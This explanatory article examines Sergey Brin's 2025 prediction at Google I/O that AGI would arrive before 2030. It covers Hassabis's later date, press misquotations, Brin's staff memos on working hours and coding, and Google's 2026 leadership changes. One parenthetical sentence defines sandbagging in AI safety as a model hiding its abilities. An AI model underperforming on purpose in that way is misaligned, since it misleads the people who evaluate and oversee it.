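# Sergey Brin's 2025 prediction that artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2030

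## What did Brin and Hassabis say at Google I/O in May 2025?

On 20 May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2030. He was on stage at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference in Mountain View, California, answering a quick question near the end of an interview with the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, answered the same question with "just after".

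Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, rather than at a single task such as chess. There is no agreed test for AGI, and some people define it more strictly than others. Axios' report on the session, *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030*, defined it fairly loosely as AI that equals or exceeds most human capabilities. Kantrowitz told his guests that some people in the field wanted to drop the term because overuse had made it meaningless. Hassabis wanted to keep it and thought the field should agree on a definition.

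Brin founded Google with Larry Page and sits on the board of its parent company, Alphabet. He has also worked on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, according to his speaker biography in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025). Google's chatbot app, also called Gemini, had 400 million monthly users at the time of the conference, according to a Google figure discussed by the hosts of the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork in *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025). By August 2026 Gemini had passed 950 million, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

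Hassabis came to AI from neuroscience and video games. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in 2023. He has also won a Nobel Prize. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported his departure as CEO in August 2026. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet.

### An interview with one guest, then two

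Google had not announced that Brin would appear. Its programme entry described a "visionary conversation" between Hassabis and Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast. Google's livestream schedule, *AI Stage*, listed only the two of them, from 3:30 to 4:30 p.m. Pacific time.

Kantrowitz (2025), in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, recalled that Brin joined as a surprise guest, walking in just as the microphone preparations had finished. Brin thanked Hassabis in front of the audience for putting up with him "crashing this fireside".

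Google's own records only partly reflect Brin's appearance. The video page, Google for Developers' *Demis Hassabis on the frontiers of AI* (2025), mentions Brin in the description, but the title names only Hassabis and the speaker line still lists two people. In Google's official recap, *Highlights from the Dialogues stage at I/O 2025*, published by 28 May, Manyika (2025) wrote that Hassabis and Brin sat down with Kantrowitz, without mentioning that Brin was a surprise guest. The surprise matters a little in judging how much weight to give Brin's date, because he was answering a question in passing and there is no sign that Google had prepared a forecast for him.

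### The exchange

The three men spent most of the conversation on data centres, reasoning models (models that use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer), smart glasses and AI-made video. With four minutes left, Kantrowitz said he had four questions and wanted to get through them as fast as possible. The first was about the future of the web, and the second was about AGI.

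He called it "kind of an under-over question", a term from betting, where a bookmaker picks a number and the bettor says whether the real figure will be below or above it. Kantrowitz picked 2030.

According to the Singju Post's transcript, Brin first responded that Kantrowitz had really put it "on that fine line", then chose before 2030. Hassabis said "just after". Kantrowitz checked each answer, and both men confirmed theirs.

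Hassabis replied that he would have to go back and work harder. Jokes followed about how one of them could ask for AGI and the other had to deliver it. Somebody said "Stop sandbagging." Brin said that they needed it this week, and Hassabis promised to come to the review. Kantrowitz then moved on to whether the two men would hire somebody who had used AI in a job interview.

Brin hesitated briefly before answering, remarking that 2030 was a fine line. The remark was his only hint about his own best guess, since someone who expected AGI in 2026 or 2045 would have had little reason to make it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, left it out and quoted only the word "Before". It described a five-second exchange in which Brin answered "without hesitation", which made him seem more certain to its readers than he had to the audience.

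### Who told whom to stop sandbagging?

To sandbag here means to give a deliberately late date to deliver early. (In AI safety, the word usually refers to a model hiding its abilities.) Accounts conflict on who used the word on stage.

The Singju Post attributes the line "Stop sandbagging" to Hassabis, but VentureBeat reports that Brin joked that Hassabis was sandbagging. The hosts of Hard Fork also attributed the accusation to Brin when they interviewed Hassabis the following day. Hassabis did not dispute their account and went on to talk about the dates.

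Brin is the more likely speaker. He had given the earlier date, so he had reason to tease Hassabis, and the next line in the transcript, the demand for AGI this week, is Brin's and reads like part of the same joke. Hassabis may have been imitating his boss. But the speaker labels in this transcript are not fully reliable. Earlier in the session, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis about a picture of a frying pan that Hassabis had shared online. The Singju Post attributes the answer to Brin, while the version that Kantrowitz edited and published himself attributes it to Hassabis, which makes more sense. The two versions also disagree about who said that a model can use tools, or even other AIs, while it thinks. On a point this small, Google's recording has more authority than any of the written accounts.

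The same few lines contain a second mix-up. Axios credited Hassabis with joking that Brin only has to call for the advance while Hassabis has to work out how to deliver it. In the transcript, the line is "I can ask for it. He needs to deliver it," so the speaker must be Brin. Axios was paraphrasing and may have combined the line with Hassabis's remark about working harder. Whoever made the joke, its point is that missing the date would be a much bigger problem for Hassabis than for Brin.

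### "Before", "just before", "by" and "around"

Brin said "before" 2030, but Axios wrote in the body of its report that he had said "just before". Axios also wrote in its headline that Google's leaders saw AGI "around 2030", and in its opening sentence that both men considered AGI likely at about that time. The American Hospital Association's *3 Health Care Takeaways from Google I/O 2025*, which cites Axios, then told hospital managers that the two had differed over whether AGI would come "by 2030 or slightly later".

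Hassabis made the same slip. When the Hard Fork hosts asked him to explain the gap, he answered that there was not much of one if Brin was "just before 2030" and he was just after. Brin did not say "just before", though he may have meant it. The slip is easy to make because Hassabis had said "just" in his own answer, the two answers came as a pair, and Brin's comment about the fine line suggests a date near 2030. But the four wordings make different claims, which becomes clear if one supposes a date on which AGI arrives.

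| Wording | Arrives in 2027 | Arrives in late 2029 | Arrives in mid-2030 | Arrives in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Just before 2030 | Doubtful | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| By 2030 | Right | Right | Depends on the reader | Wrong |
| Around 2030 | Doubtful | Right | Right | Right |

"Before 2030" means no later than 31 December 2029. "By 2030" is vaguer, since some people take it to include the year 2030 and others do not. "Around 2030" has no exact cutoff, so a miss of a year or two would not refute it. It covers both Brin's answer and Hassabis's, which is presumably why a headline writer would choose it.

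Kantrowitz asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030, which left out the year 2030 itself. If AGI arrived in June 2030, Brin would be wrong, and Hassabis would be right only if "after 2030" meant after the start of that year. Earlier in the session, Hassabis had given a looser estimate of five to ten years, or roughly 2030 to 2035.

VentureBeat changed the subject of the forecast as well as its tone, writing in a subheading that the two men disagreed about when superintelligence would arrive. Kantrowitz had not asked about superintelligence, which means AI more capable than any human and is a more demanding standard than AGI.

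### What Brin left out

Brin gave no probability, and nobody on stage asked him for one. He only had to pick a side in an under-over question. If he answered as though betting at even odds, he thought AGI before 2030 was more likely than not, but his probability could have been 51% or 95%. His fine-line remark suggests the lower end, though that is an inference from a few offhand words.

Brin also didn't define AGI. Kantrowitz had asked Hassabis what the term means, and Hassabis set a demanding standard, a system that can do what the best human minds in history have done. Brin neither accepted nor rejected it. The closest he came to a definition was in answer to a different question, when he said that AGI was a bit of a spectrum and "not like a completely precise thing". He may have been using the standard Hassabis had given minutes earlier, or an easier one. His words fit either, though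 the prediction would be quite different in each case.

Brin also gave no reasons for the date. Earlier, he had guessed that better algorithms would matter even more than more computing power, and he thought that the gains from reasoning models had barely begun. He might have used these points to argue for his prediction, but he did not connect either to 2030, and the format gave him no time to. Hassabis gave no reasons in the quick round either.

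### Brin's other forecasts from the same stage

Some minutes before the question about 2030, Kantrowitz asked Brin whether he had come back to work at Google because of the race to build powerful AI. Brin said it was more the scientific moment, but added that "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI". VentureBeat opened its story with this line and by the end described it as something Brin "confidently predicted". But Brin had stated an intention. The head of any rival laboratory might say the same about their own model, so the statement is little evidence of how likely Google is to get there first. Combined with his later answer, it would mean a Gemini model reaching AGI before 2030, but Brin never made that connection himself.

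Brin was more guarded when Kantrowitz asked whether it would be "game over" once one company reached AGI, or whether Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and China might all have it. He supposed that one company, country or other entity would get there first, but could also imagine more than one arriving at about the same time, because the threshold is blurry. He expected others to follow, saying that AI companies already match and overtake each other quickly, and that seeing somebody else succeed encourages the rest. Hassabis agreed that some organisations would probably arrive first, but was more concerned that those first systems should be reliable and safe.

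Brin had no doubt that AI would be "vastly more transformative" than the web and mobile phones had been, but he would not guess what form the change would take. The first question of the quick round, just before the one about AGI, was what the web would look like in ten years. He answered that, at the rate AI was progressing, ten years was far beyond what anyone could see, for the whole world as much as for the web. This is consistent with his AGI prediction, since May 2035 was more than five years after the latest point at which he expected AGI. Search Engine Journal reported that he still had no answer in June 2026 when asked what comes after AGI.

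## Why was Brin back at Google, and what did he ask of its staff?

When Brin joined Hassabis on stage at I/O, it had been more than five years since he held an executive post. Alphabet (2019) announced on 3 December that Brin was stepping down as president and Larry Page as chief executive. Both stayed on the board.

In a talk at Stanford University, Brin later called retiring "the worst decision" (Stanford eCorner transcript, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He had planned to sit in cafés and study physics, but the pandemic closed the cafés about a month after he retired. He felt himself "spiraling" and losing his sharpness. When Google let a few people back into its offices, he started going in occasionally, then spent more and more time on what later became Gemini.

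Press accounts usually begin later, with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The New York Times, in *Google's Sergey Brin Asks Workers to Spend More Time In the Office* (2025), reported that he returned after the launch to help a company that had lost its advantage in AI. The accounts are consistent if he came back gradually. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami* (2025), Brin recalled that an OpenAI employee named Dan asked him at a party what he was doing with himself at the greatest moment in the history of computer science. Brin was already going into the office a little, and he decided Dan was right.

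By 2023 Brin was in the office three or four times a week, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He held weekly discussions of new AI research with employees and was involved in some hiring.

At I/O in May 2025, Brin said he was at Google "pretty much every day", according to The Singju Post. He worked mostly with the people who train Gemini's main text models, in both pre-training, the first and largest stage, and post-training, the later stage that refines the model. He told the audience that no computer scientist should be retired at such a moment, and Kantrowitz put that line under the headline when he published the interview.

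Brin was also returning to a problem he had helped create. At Stanford, he said Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting in AI after its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, about eight years earlier. Brin was still president of Alphabet for roughly the first two of those years. He said Google spent too little on computing power to scale up the design and was too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things". OpenAI, which had hired some of Google's people, went ahead.

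### The February 2025 memo

On 26 February 2025, about three months before I/O, Brin posted a memo to the employees who work on Gemini. The New York Times reported it first, CoStar News (2025) saw a copy, and The Verge published the full text in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*.

Brin wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He did not say when he expected the race to end. He then gave nine short points of advice.

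Brin's first request was about code. He expected AGI to come when AI starts to improve itself, at first with a lot of human help, so he thought Gemini's programming ability mattered most. He wanted Gemini to work well on Google's own code, and he wanted the staff he was writing to to become the most efficient programmers and AI scientists in the world by using Google's own AI.

That last request conflicted with Google's own rules. Brin said in the Miami interview that he had recently had "a big tiff" inside the company because an internal web page listed Gemini among the tools employees were not allowed to use for coding. Nobody enforced the rule, he said, but it took him "a shocking period of time" to get it changed.

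Brin's second point was about working hours, and it drew most of the headlines. He wrote that, in his experience, "about 60 hours a week is the sweet spot" for productivity. The New York Times began its quotation at "60 hours", which made a personal impression sound more like a finding. Brin added that some people work much longer but "can burn out or lose creativity". Of those who worked less than 60 hours, he criticized only a small number who "put in the bare minimum to get by", calling them unproductive and demoralizing to everyone else.

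He also recommended being in the office at least every weekday, and wanted people working on the same thing to sit together. Most of his other points were about engineering, such as choosing simple solutions, testing ideas in small experiments first, and not having to wait 20 minutes to run a bit of code.

In his final point, Brin complained that Google "can't keep building nanny products". He thought its products were "overrun with filters and punts" (a punt is a reply that dodges the user's request) and that Google should trust its users. The Verge took this as a push to remove Gemini's guardrails. It may have been, but Brin did not say which filters he meant, and refusing to answer a harmless question is different from refusing to help with something dangerous.

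Brin's requests were not company policy. Google still officially required three days a week in the office, and its spokeswoman declined to comment on the memo. Brin had no formal role beyond his board seat, and the people he was addressing worked for Hassabis, but his advice was harder to ignore than most board members' because he was a founder.

### What critics said

Some employees found the memo ironic, according to The Verge. Brin was recommending what amounted to 12-hour days, although he and Page had arguably left Google without direction when they stepped back in 2019, just before the AI boom.

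Wilkins, in *Google Cofounder Exhorts Employees to Work 60-Hour Weeks to Create AI*, raised a different objection, that Brin was asking people to work harder on technology designed to replace them. Brin did not write about replacing anyone, but he wanted AI that could do the programming and research that improve AI. That was much of his readers' work, so the objection follows fairly directly from his plan.

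Brin's figure of 60 hours a week was 50% above the standard 40-hour week, Ma (2025) noted in *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, first published on 28 February 2025. Brin accepted that long hours can burn people out but placed the danger well above 60 hours, and he offered no evidence for that threshold.

### Is 60 hours a sweet spot?

The best-known evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) used records that government investigators collected, mostly in 1916. They contained 122 weekly observations of four groups of workers, who turned, milled, sized or bored shell parts. Most of the workers were women, and working weeks across the groups ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. The factories counted output carefully because they paid by the piece.

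Output rose in proportion to hours worked, up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour week.

The table shows roughly what this means for Brin's figure if output is proportional to hours up to 49 and then levels off smoothly to a peak at 63. Output for a 49-hour week is set to 100.

| Hours per week | Total output | Output per hour |
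|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82 | 100 |
| 49 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 114 | 93 |
| 63 | 114 | 89 |
| 70 | 111 | 78 |

If Brin meant the week in which a person gets the most done, 60 hours is close to the peak. But economists usually use "productivity" to mean output per hour, which fell among the munitions workers once they worked more than 49 hours a week.

The gain from the last 11 hours may also be smaller than the table suggests. Soon's *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* quotes a simpler estimate from Pencavel's study: in weeks of 49 hours or longer, 1% more hours was associated with only 0.17% more output. On that estimate, a 60-hour week yields about 3.5% more output than a 49-hour week, though the true gain could be zero.

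Working on Sunday also cut output by about 10% for the same number of weekly hours. Six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

A long week may also harm work in the next one. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, a follow-up on munitions workers, Pencavel (2016) looked at consecutive weeks together and argued that long weeks leave too little time to recover. The original study may also understate the harm from long hours because it measured only people who turned up, and long hours made workers more likely to be off sick.

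The relationship between hours and output can differ in other jobs. Soon also describes a 2017 study by Collewet and Sauermann of a modern call centre, where working 1% more hours in a day was associated with handling about 0.9% more calls, with no threshold. Neither study assigned hours at random, so something else could explain part of either pattern. Wartime pressure may also have kept the munitions workers going when they would otherwise have slowed down.

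The larger difficulty is that AI research output isn't measured in units like shells or phone calls. A tired researcher can spend weeks on an experiment that a rested one might drop, so fatigue could do more harm in research than on a production line, though neither study tested this. It could also do less harm, because researchers have more varied work and more control over it. The munitions data therefore neither confirm nor refute Brin's number for his own staff, and the only support he gave for it was his experience.

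### The coding push of 2026

By April 2026, Brin had moved from "final race" to "final sprint", a phrase he used in another internal memo. The Information reported the memo, and The Decoder summarised it in *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. Brin wrote that Google urgently had to catch up in AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and turn its models into "primary developers" of code.

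Google DeepMind had set up a team of researchers and engineers for this under Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run pre-training for its models. The team worked on long programming tasks, such as writing software from scratch. Google DeepMind formed it partly because Google's own researchers thought Anthropic had better coding tools. Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, were directly involved.

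This time Brin didn't just recommend but required that every Gemini engineer use Google's internal agents for complex tasks, about a year after he fought to get Gemini off the list of forbidden coding tools. Google also ranked its teams by how much they used an internal coding tool called Jetski, though this doesn't measure whether the tool makes them faster.

In the 2025 memo, better coding was a step towards the goal. Brin told employees that it would lead towards AI that can improve itself. A good coding agent, combined with AI that handles mathematics and runs experiments, could eventually automate much of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Wilkins's objection therefore applies more strongly to the 2026 plan than to the original memo.

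According to the Reuters report *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), Brin also addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall in April and urged Google DeepMind to move faster. Anthropic had just pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. One of Cai's anonymous sources said that Brin had used his influence as a founder to steer resources towards self-improving AI. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his involvement.

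### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Google changed the leadership of its AI laboratory. In messages to staff that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis said that Hassabis had handed over day-to-day management when he became chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, but would continue to run the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He is responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

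Jeff Dean, who had spent 27 years at Google, left to start a company with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Oriol Vinyals, who had initially led Gemini's technical work with Dean, also left, according to Cai. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and co-wrote the transformer paper, had already announced in June that he was going to OpenAI, Tech Brew reported.

There is little evidence that Brin brought about these changes. One of Cai's sources said that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu, but Pichai and Hassabis did not mention Brin in their messages, and Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had been discussing a new role for a long time. The handover had also been under way for years. Two sources told Cai that Hassabis had passed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after getting it started in 2023, and five said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. At I/O, Brin had joked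 that he could ask for AGI and Hassabis had to deliver it, but that job now belongs mainly to Kavukcuoglu.

### Did Brin revive Gemini?

Gemini 3, released in November 2025, briefly put Google ahead of its competitors, and some of the credit went to the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, wrote that the two were driving Google's resurgence. He quoted Hassabis as saying Brin had been "in the weeds, programming".

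Brin was more modest about his role. In June 2026, a host at a Google DeepMind event told him that many people attributed Gemini's progress to his comeback. Brin replied that it was "a little bit exaggerated" how much his presence was helping and credited the team, according to the transcript in *Where Frontier AI Is Headed* (2026). Both men had reason to be generous, since Brin was speaking at his own company's event and Hassabis was talking about a founder. But Brin had also played down his programming a year earlier in Miami, where he called his code submissions minor and said he needed to submit some code just to run basic experiments.

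Gemini's later record weakens the rescue story. Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook Gemini 3, and by August 2026 Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it still lagged in areas such as coding. Cai's sources blamed limited computing capacity, disagreements among Gemini's many leaders, and bureaucracy. Brin was at Google during both Gemini's rise and its slump, so his presence alone cannot explain either.

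In September, Fischer (2026) told Brazilian readers in *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini* that Google's founder had returned to try to "save" Gemini. By then Brin had been back for at least three years. At the June event, he described his job as "rabble rouser", someone who pushes Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team to go faster.

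## Why did two leaders of the same company give different dates?

The day after the session, the Hard Fork hosts said Hassabis and Brin presumably saw the same information and research plans. They asked Hassabis what Brin was seeing that he was not, or vice versa.

Hassabis explained only his own date. He said the two dates were not far apart, and that his had hardly changed since he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The founders had expected to need roughly 20 years, or until about 2030, and he thought they were on track. He put most of the probability between five and ten years out. This range was wide partly because anything that far ahead is hard to predict, and partly because he did not know how many more breakthroughs AGI would take. The definition of AGI added more uncertainty, and his own bar had always been high.

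The hosts' premise was only partly right. Brin and Hassabis could read the same plans, but Brin spent most of his time with the people training Gemini's text models, while Hassabis ran a laboratory that also worked on robotics, video and biology. Watching text models improve every day may have led Brin to think less about what robots still can't do. This is a guess, and there is better evidence that the two men meant different things by AGI.

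### What Hassabis means by AGI

On stage at I/O, Hassabis said that people were confusing two ideas, according to The Singju Post. One is AI that can do what a typical person can, which would be very important economically but which he would call "typical human intelligence". He keeps the term AGI for a system that can do everything the human brain can do "as an architecture", meaning everything any human brain has ever done. His examples were Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. Mozart could not have worked out relativity, but he had the same kind of brain as Einstein, so an AGI would have to be capable of both men's work. Hassabis compares AI with the human brain because it is the only evidence we have that general intelligence is possible.

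He also wants an AGI to be consistent. In May 2025 anybody could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a school maths problem it got wrong or a simple game it could not play. He thought finding such a flaw in an AGI should take a team of experts a couple of months.

In July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis described how he would test for AGI. He would try the system on tens of thousands of mental tasks that people can do, and give a few hundred of the world's leading experts a month or two to look for its flaws in their own subjects. He would also look for feats of originality. A system that had read only what people had written by 1900 might come up with special and general relativity, as Einstein did, or a system might invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. He would probably want to see several such feats in different fields.

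Fridman objected that the experts would soon take the system's abilities for granted and seize on one weakness, and that people have obvious weaknesses too. He wondered whether a single astonishing achievement would be a better sign, like Move 37, the unforeseen move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hassabis liked the idea but kept the consistency check as well. Fridman had a point, because no person could spend two months with several hundred specialists without revealing an obvious gap, so Hassabis expects more consistency from an AGI than anyone expects from a person.

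Someone could share all of Hassabis's technical expectations and still predict AGI before 2030 by using a looser definition. If by 2029 AI could do nearly any office job as well as the people who do it now, but had never produced an important scientific theory, many people would say AGI had arrived. Hassabis would not. He told Hard Fork that matching a typical person would be a big milestone "but not in my view enough".

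### What Hassabis thought was missing

Hassabis told the I/O audience that AGI might take one or two more breakthroughs. In July he said the odds were about 50/50 that scaling up existing methods would be enough without new ideas, and that perhaps half of Google DeepMind's resources were going into new ideas.

One gap was true invention. Models could already solve some mathematical conjectures, but he knew of none that could propose an important one, or a new theory in physics. On Hard Fork, he gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of an important conjecture. He thought inventing something that significant was much harder than solving a conjecture someone else had posed.

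Hassabis also wanted much more accurate world models, the internal models an AI uses to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. He illustrated the value of looking ahead with DeepMind's game-playing programs. They were at about master level when they played the model's first idea, and far beyond any world champion when they worked through possible moves before choosing. The difference was more than 600 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A player with a 600-point lead should score about 97% against the weaker player.

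Looking ahead works so well in Go because the fixed rules let the program predict exactly what position each move leads to. A model of the real world contains errors, and Hassabis warned that they can compound over a long plan. If a model predicted each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a 100-step plan right only about 37% of the time. Hassabis did see progress in Google's new video model, Veo 3, which had amazed him with how well it modeled light and gravity. He had once had to program both by hand for computer games.

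Kantrowitz suggested that self-improving systems might bring AGI sooner. A week earlier, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models propose computer programs, an automatic check scores them, and the best ones go into the next round. Hassabis agreed that a self-improvement loop could speed up progress. His company's AlphaZero had taught itself chess and Go from scratch in under 24 hours, but he pointed out that games are narrow and well described, while the real world is far messier.

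He told Fridman that AlphaEvolve was good at improving a particular thing, such as a method for multiplying matrices, but that "make a better version of yourself" was too vague an instruction for it. He doubted that such a system could have invented the transformer in 2017. These limits matter for Brin's date because Brin's idea of AGI is built around self-improvement.

### What Brin means by AGI

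At I/O, Brin's only comment on the definition of AGI was that it is a bit of a spectrum. He gave a definition on 3 June 2026 at AGI House, which hosts events for AI developers. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It* quotes him as saying he thinks of AGI as the idea that "the AI can actually improve itself". He added that other people take AGI to mean AI that can do anything a person can do, and that they are "probably" more correct.

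He explained that the choice matters because doing anything a person can do includes acting in the physical world, which requires good world models and robotics, while an AI that improves itself mainly needs to write code and run experiments on computers. At I/O, Hassabis had said that an AGI would have to understand its surroundings and that its abilities should include robotics. Brin had reason to expect robots to take a while. In his Miami interview, published by The Singju Post, he recalled that Google had bought and later sold about five robotics companies, and that the software had never been quite good enough.

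If Brin already had self-improvement in mind in May 2025, he could have left robots out of his forecast, which would help explain his earlier date. But he gave this definition a year after the prediction, so it is an inference that he was using it in 2025. His February 2025 memo offers some support because it also linked AGI to self-improvement. However, the memo described self-improvement as the way AGI comes about, and an AI could improve itself well before it could do everything a person can.

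Brin gave no competing definition in his other talks. When Stanford's president asked him at the university in December 2025 whether AI would be able to do everything humans can, he replied that nobody knew. He treated what AI could do that a person cannot as a separate question, which he called the superintelligence question. Stanford eCorner's transcript of the talk contains neither a definition of AGI nor a date for its arrival.

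A month later, Brin joined a panel discussion in Aspen, Colorado, after a lecture by the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown on AGI and the future of science. Aspen Public Radio's *Training Sand to Think* (2026) dates the event to 14 January. Brin also gives no definition of AGI or date for it in a seven-minute extract, *Short Preview of Sabrina debating AGI with Google founder Sergey Brin* (2026). One speaker in the extract says that human experts will have a role "for a long time" and, when asked how long, replies "we'll see". The transcript attributes these words to the physicist Sabrina Pasterski, but it mixes up the speakers elsewhere, so they are poor evidence of either panellist's views.

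Brin also didn't say how much of the work of improving AI a system would have to do without human help to meet his definition. By May 2025 AlphaEvolve had already found improvements to chip design and to the matrix multiplication that AI training depends on, though people chose the problems. If any contribution to better AI counted as self-improvement, AGI would have begun to arrive before Kantrowitz asked his question. Brin evidently meant more than that, since he said in Miami that the systems of the time were "not like quite AGI yet".

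### Did Brin expect faster progress?

Apart from definitions, Brin may simply have expected faster progress. At I/O he supported his bet on algorithms over computing power with the example of the n-body problem, which involves calculating how objects move under one another's gravity. As he remembered it, better algorithms had sped up these calculations more than better computers had, even though the number of transistors on a chip had doubled regularly for decades, as Moore's law describes.

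For example, the obvious way to simulate a million stars is to calculate the pull between every pair, which means about 500 billion pairs at each step. A faster method treats a distant cluster of stars as one object, so the number of calculations grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of stars. For a million stars, that is about 20 million calculations. Leaving aside the extra work in each calculation, the the second method is about 25,000 times faster. If computers double in speed every two years, the same gain from hardware would take about 29 years.

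At Stanford, Brin went further and said that algorithmic progress in AI had outpaced scaling over the past decade or so. He said companies like Google would always want as much computing power as they could get, but he called it "the dessert" after the main course of algorithmic work.

The argument gives some reason to expect fast progress, but it does not support 2029 or any other specific year, because new ideas are harder to schedule than data centres. The n-body problem is also a fixed task that people already knew how to do slowly, whereas nobody had even a slow method for AGI. Hassabis did not dispute Brin's point at I/O. He had just said that progress needed both scale and new ideas, and Brin agreed.

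They may have differed more over how new the ideas had to be. When asked at AGI House whether transformers were sufficient for AGI, Brin guessed that something close to them could be, but noted that the design had already changed a good deal since the original paper. That sounds more optimistic than Hassabis's 50/50 estimate from the previous July, although a big enough change to the transformer might count as one of Hassabis's breakthroughs. Brin was also speaking a year later, after more progress.

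### How small could the disagreement be?

Neither man gave a probability on stage, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose Brin's median date was mid-2029, meaning he thought AGI equally likely to arrive before or after then, and Hassabis's was the start of 2031. Suppose also that each man's uncertainty followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of four years, so that each saw about a two-thirds chance of AGI arriving within four years of his median date.

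The end of 2029 is half a year (an eighth of a standard deviation) after Brin's median and a year (a quarter of a standard deviation) before Hassabis's. Brin would therefore put the chance of AGI before 2030 at about 55%, and Hassabis at about 40%. If asked whether AGI will arrive before 2030, Brin would say yes and Hassabis would say no, even though their medians are only 18 months apart and Brin would see about a 45% chance of being wrong.

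The bell curve is flawed here because it extends into the past, which implies that Brin saw about a 15% chance that AGI had already arrived when Kantrowitz asked. A lopsided curve that starts on the day of the interview avoids this and barely changes the result, as the table shows. A narrower bell curve widens the gap between the two men.

| Assumed curve | Brin: chance before 2030 | Hassabis: chance before 2030 |
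|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation of four years | 55% | 40% |
| Normal, standard deviation of two years | 60% | 31% |
| Lognormal from May 2025 (0.7 on the log scale) | 56% | 39% |

Different definitions of AGI could explain the whole 18-month gap. Both men might have expected AI to match a typical person in mid-2029 and Einstein a year and a half later, but used "AGI" for different milestones. They could also have shared a definition and disagreed about the pace of progress. It is impossible to tell which from their one-word answers, and Kantrowitz did not ask them to use the same definition.

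### Do Hassabis's own figures fit together?

Hassabis gave more dates than Brin did. Besides "just after" 2030, he had given a range of 2030 to 2035 at I/O. "Just after" 2030 is at the early end of that range, and so is 2030 itself, when the 20-year plan of 2010 would end. DeepMind was therefore "on track" only if AGI arrived near the start of the period he thought likely, rather than at its middle, in late 2032.

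In July 2025, Fridman told Hassabis that he had estimated AGI by 2030. Hassabis weakened this to a "sort of 50% chance" in the next five years, "so by 2030 let's say". Five years from then is July 2030, so he probably meant to include at least part of that year. A median around the middle of 2030 is consistent with "just after".

It fits less well with what he had told Hard Fork. If more than half of the probability lay between five and ten years out, less than half could lie in the first five. He could have meant something like 45% in the first five years, 52% in the next five and 3% later, and rounded the first figure up. But 3% is very little for a date after 2035, given that he thought AGI was as likely as not to need new ideas. More likely, he was speaking loosely both times. His statements are consistent as rough descriptions of a best guess of 2030 or 2031, with more room for delay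 than for early arrival, but they don't support a more exact forecast.

### Motives and roles

VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance* attributed the different dates to temperament. It portrayed Brin as a competitor "chasing scale and first-mover advantage" and Hassabis as a scientist urging caution. Its point about Hassabis's stricter definition of AGI holds up, but its description of Brin as chasing scale does not fit his remarks about algorithms, which the same article quotes.

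A simpler explanation is that each man gave the date that suited his job. Brin wanted Google's AI staff to work faster, and an early date adds urgency. Hassabis had noticed many of the Gemini team in the front row. As Brin joked, Hassabis was the one who had to deliver, so he had reason to allow extra time.

This is conjecture, and there are some signs against it. Brin's best opportunity to use a deadline was the February memo, but he gave no date there or at Stanford. In Miami he mentioned five years, but only as the time "a lot of people" gave for the singularity, a point beyond which AI makes the future very hard to predict.

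Hassabis says he has held roughly the same date since 2010, which, if true, makes it seem even less likely that the date came from the pressures of 2025. If responsibility for running the laboratory had been keeping his estimate late, the estimate should have moved earlier once he gave up that role in August 2026. But Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he had already allowed for 2029 that May, while still in charge. After the handover, the newsletter The AI Corner reported that he still gave AGI odds of roughly 50% by 2030.

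## How was the prediction received, and how does it stand now?

Reporters in May 2025 treated Brin's answer mainly as news about Google and paid little attention to whether the date was likely to be right. Neither Axios nor VentureBeat quoted an outside expert about the date.

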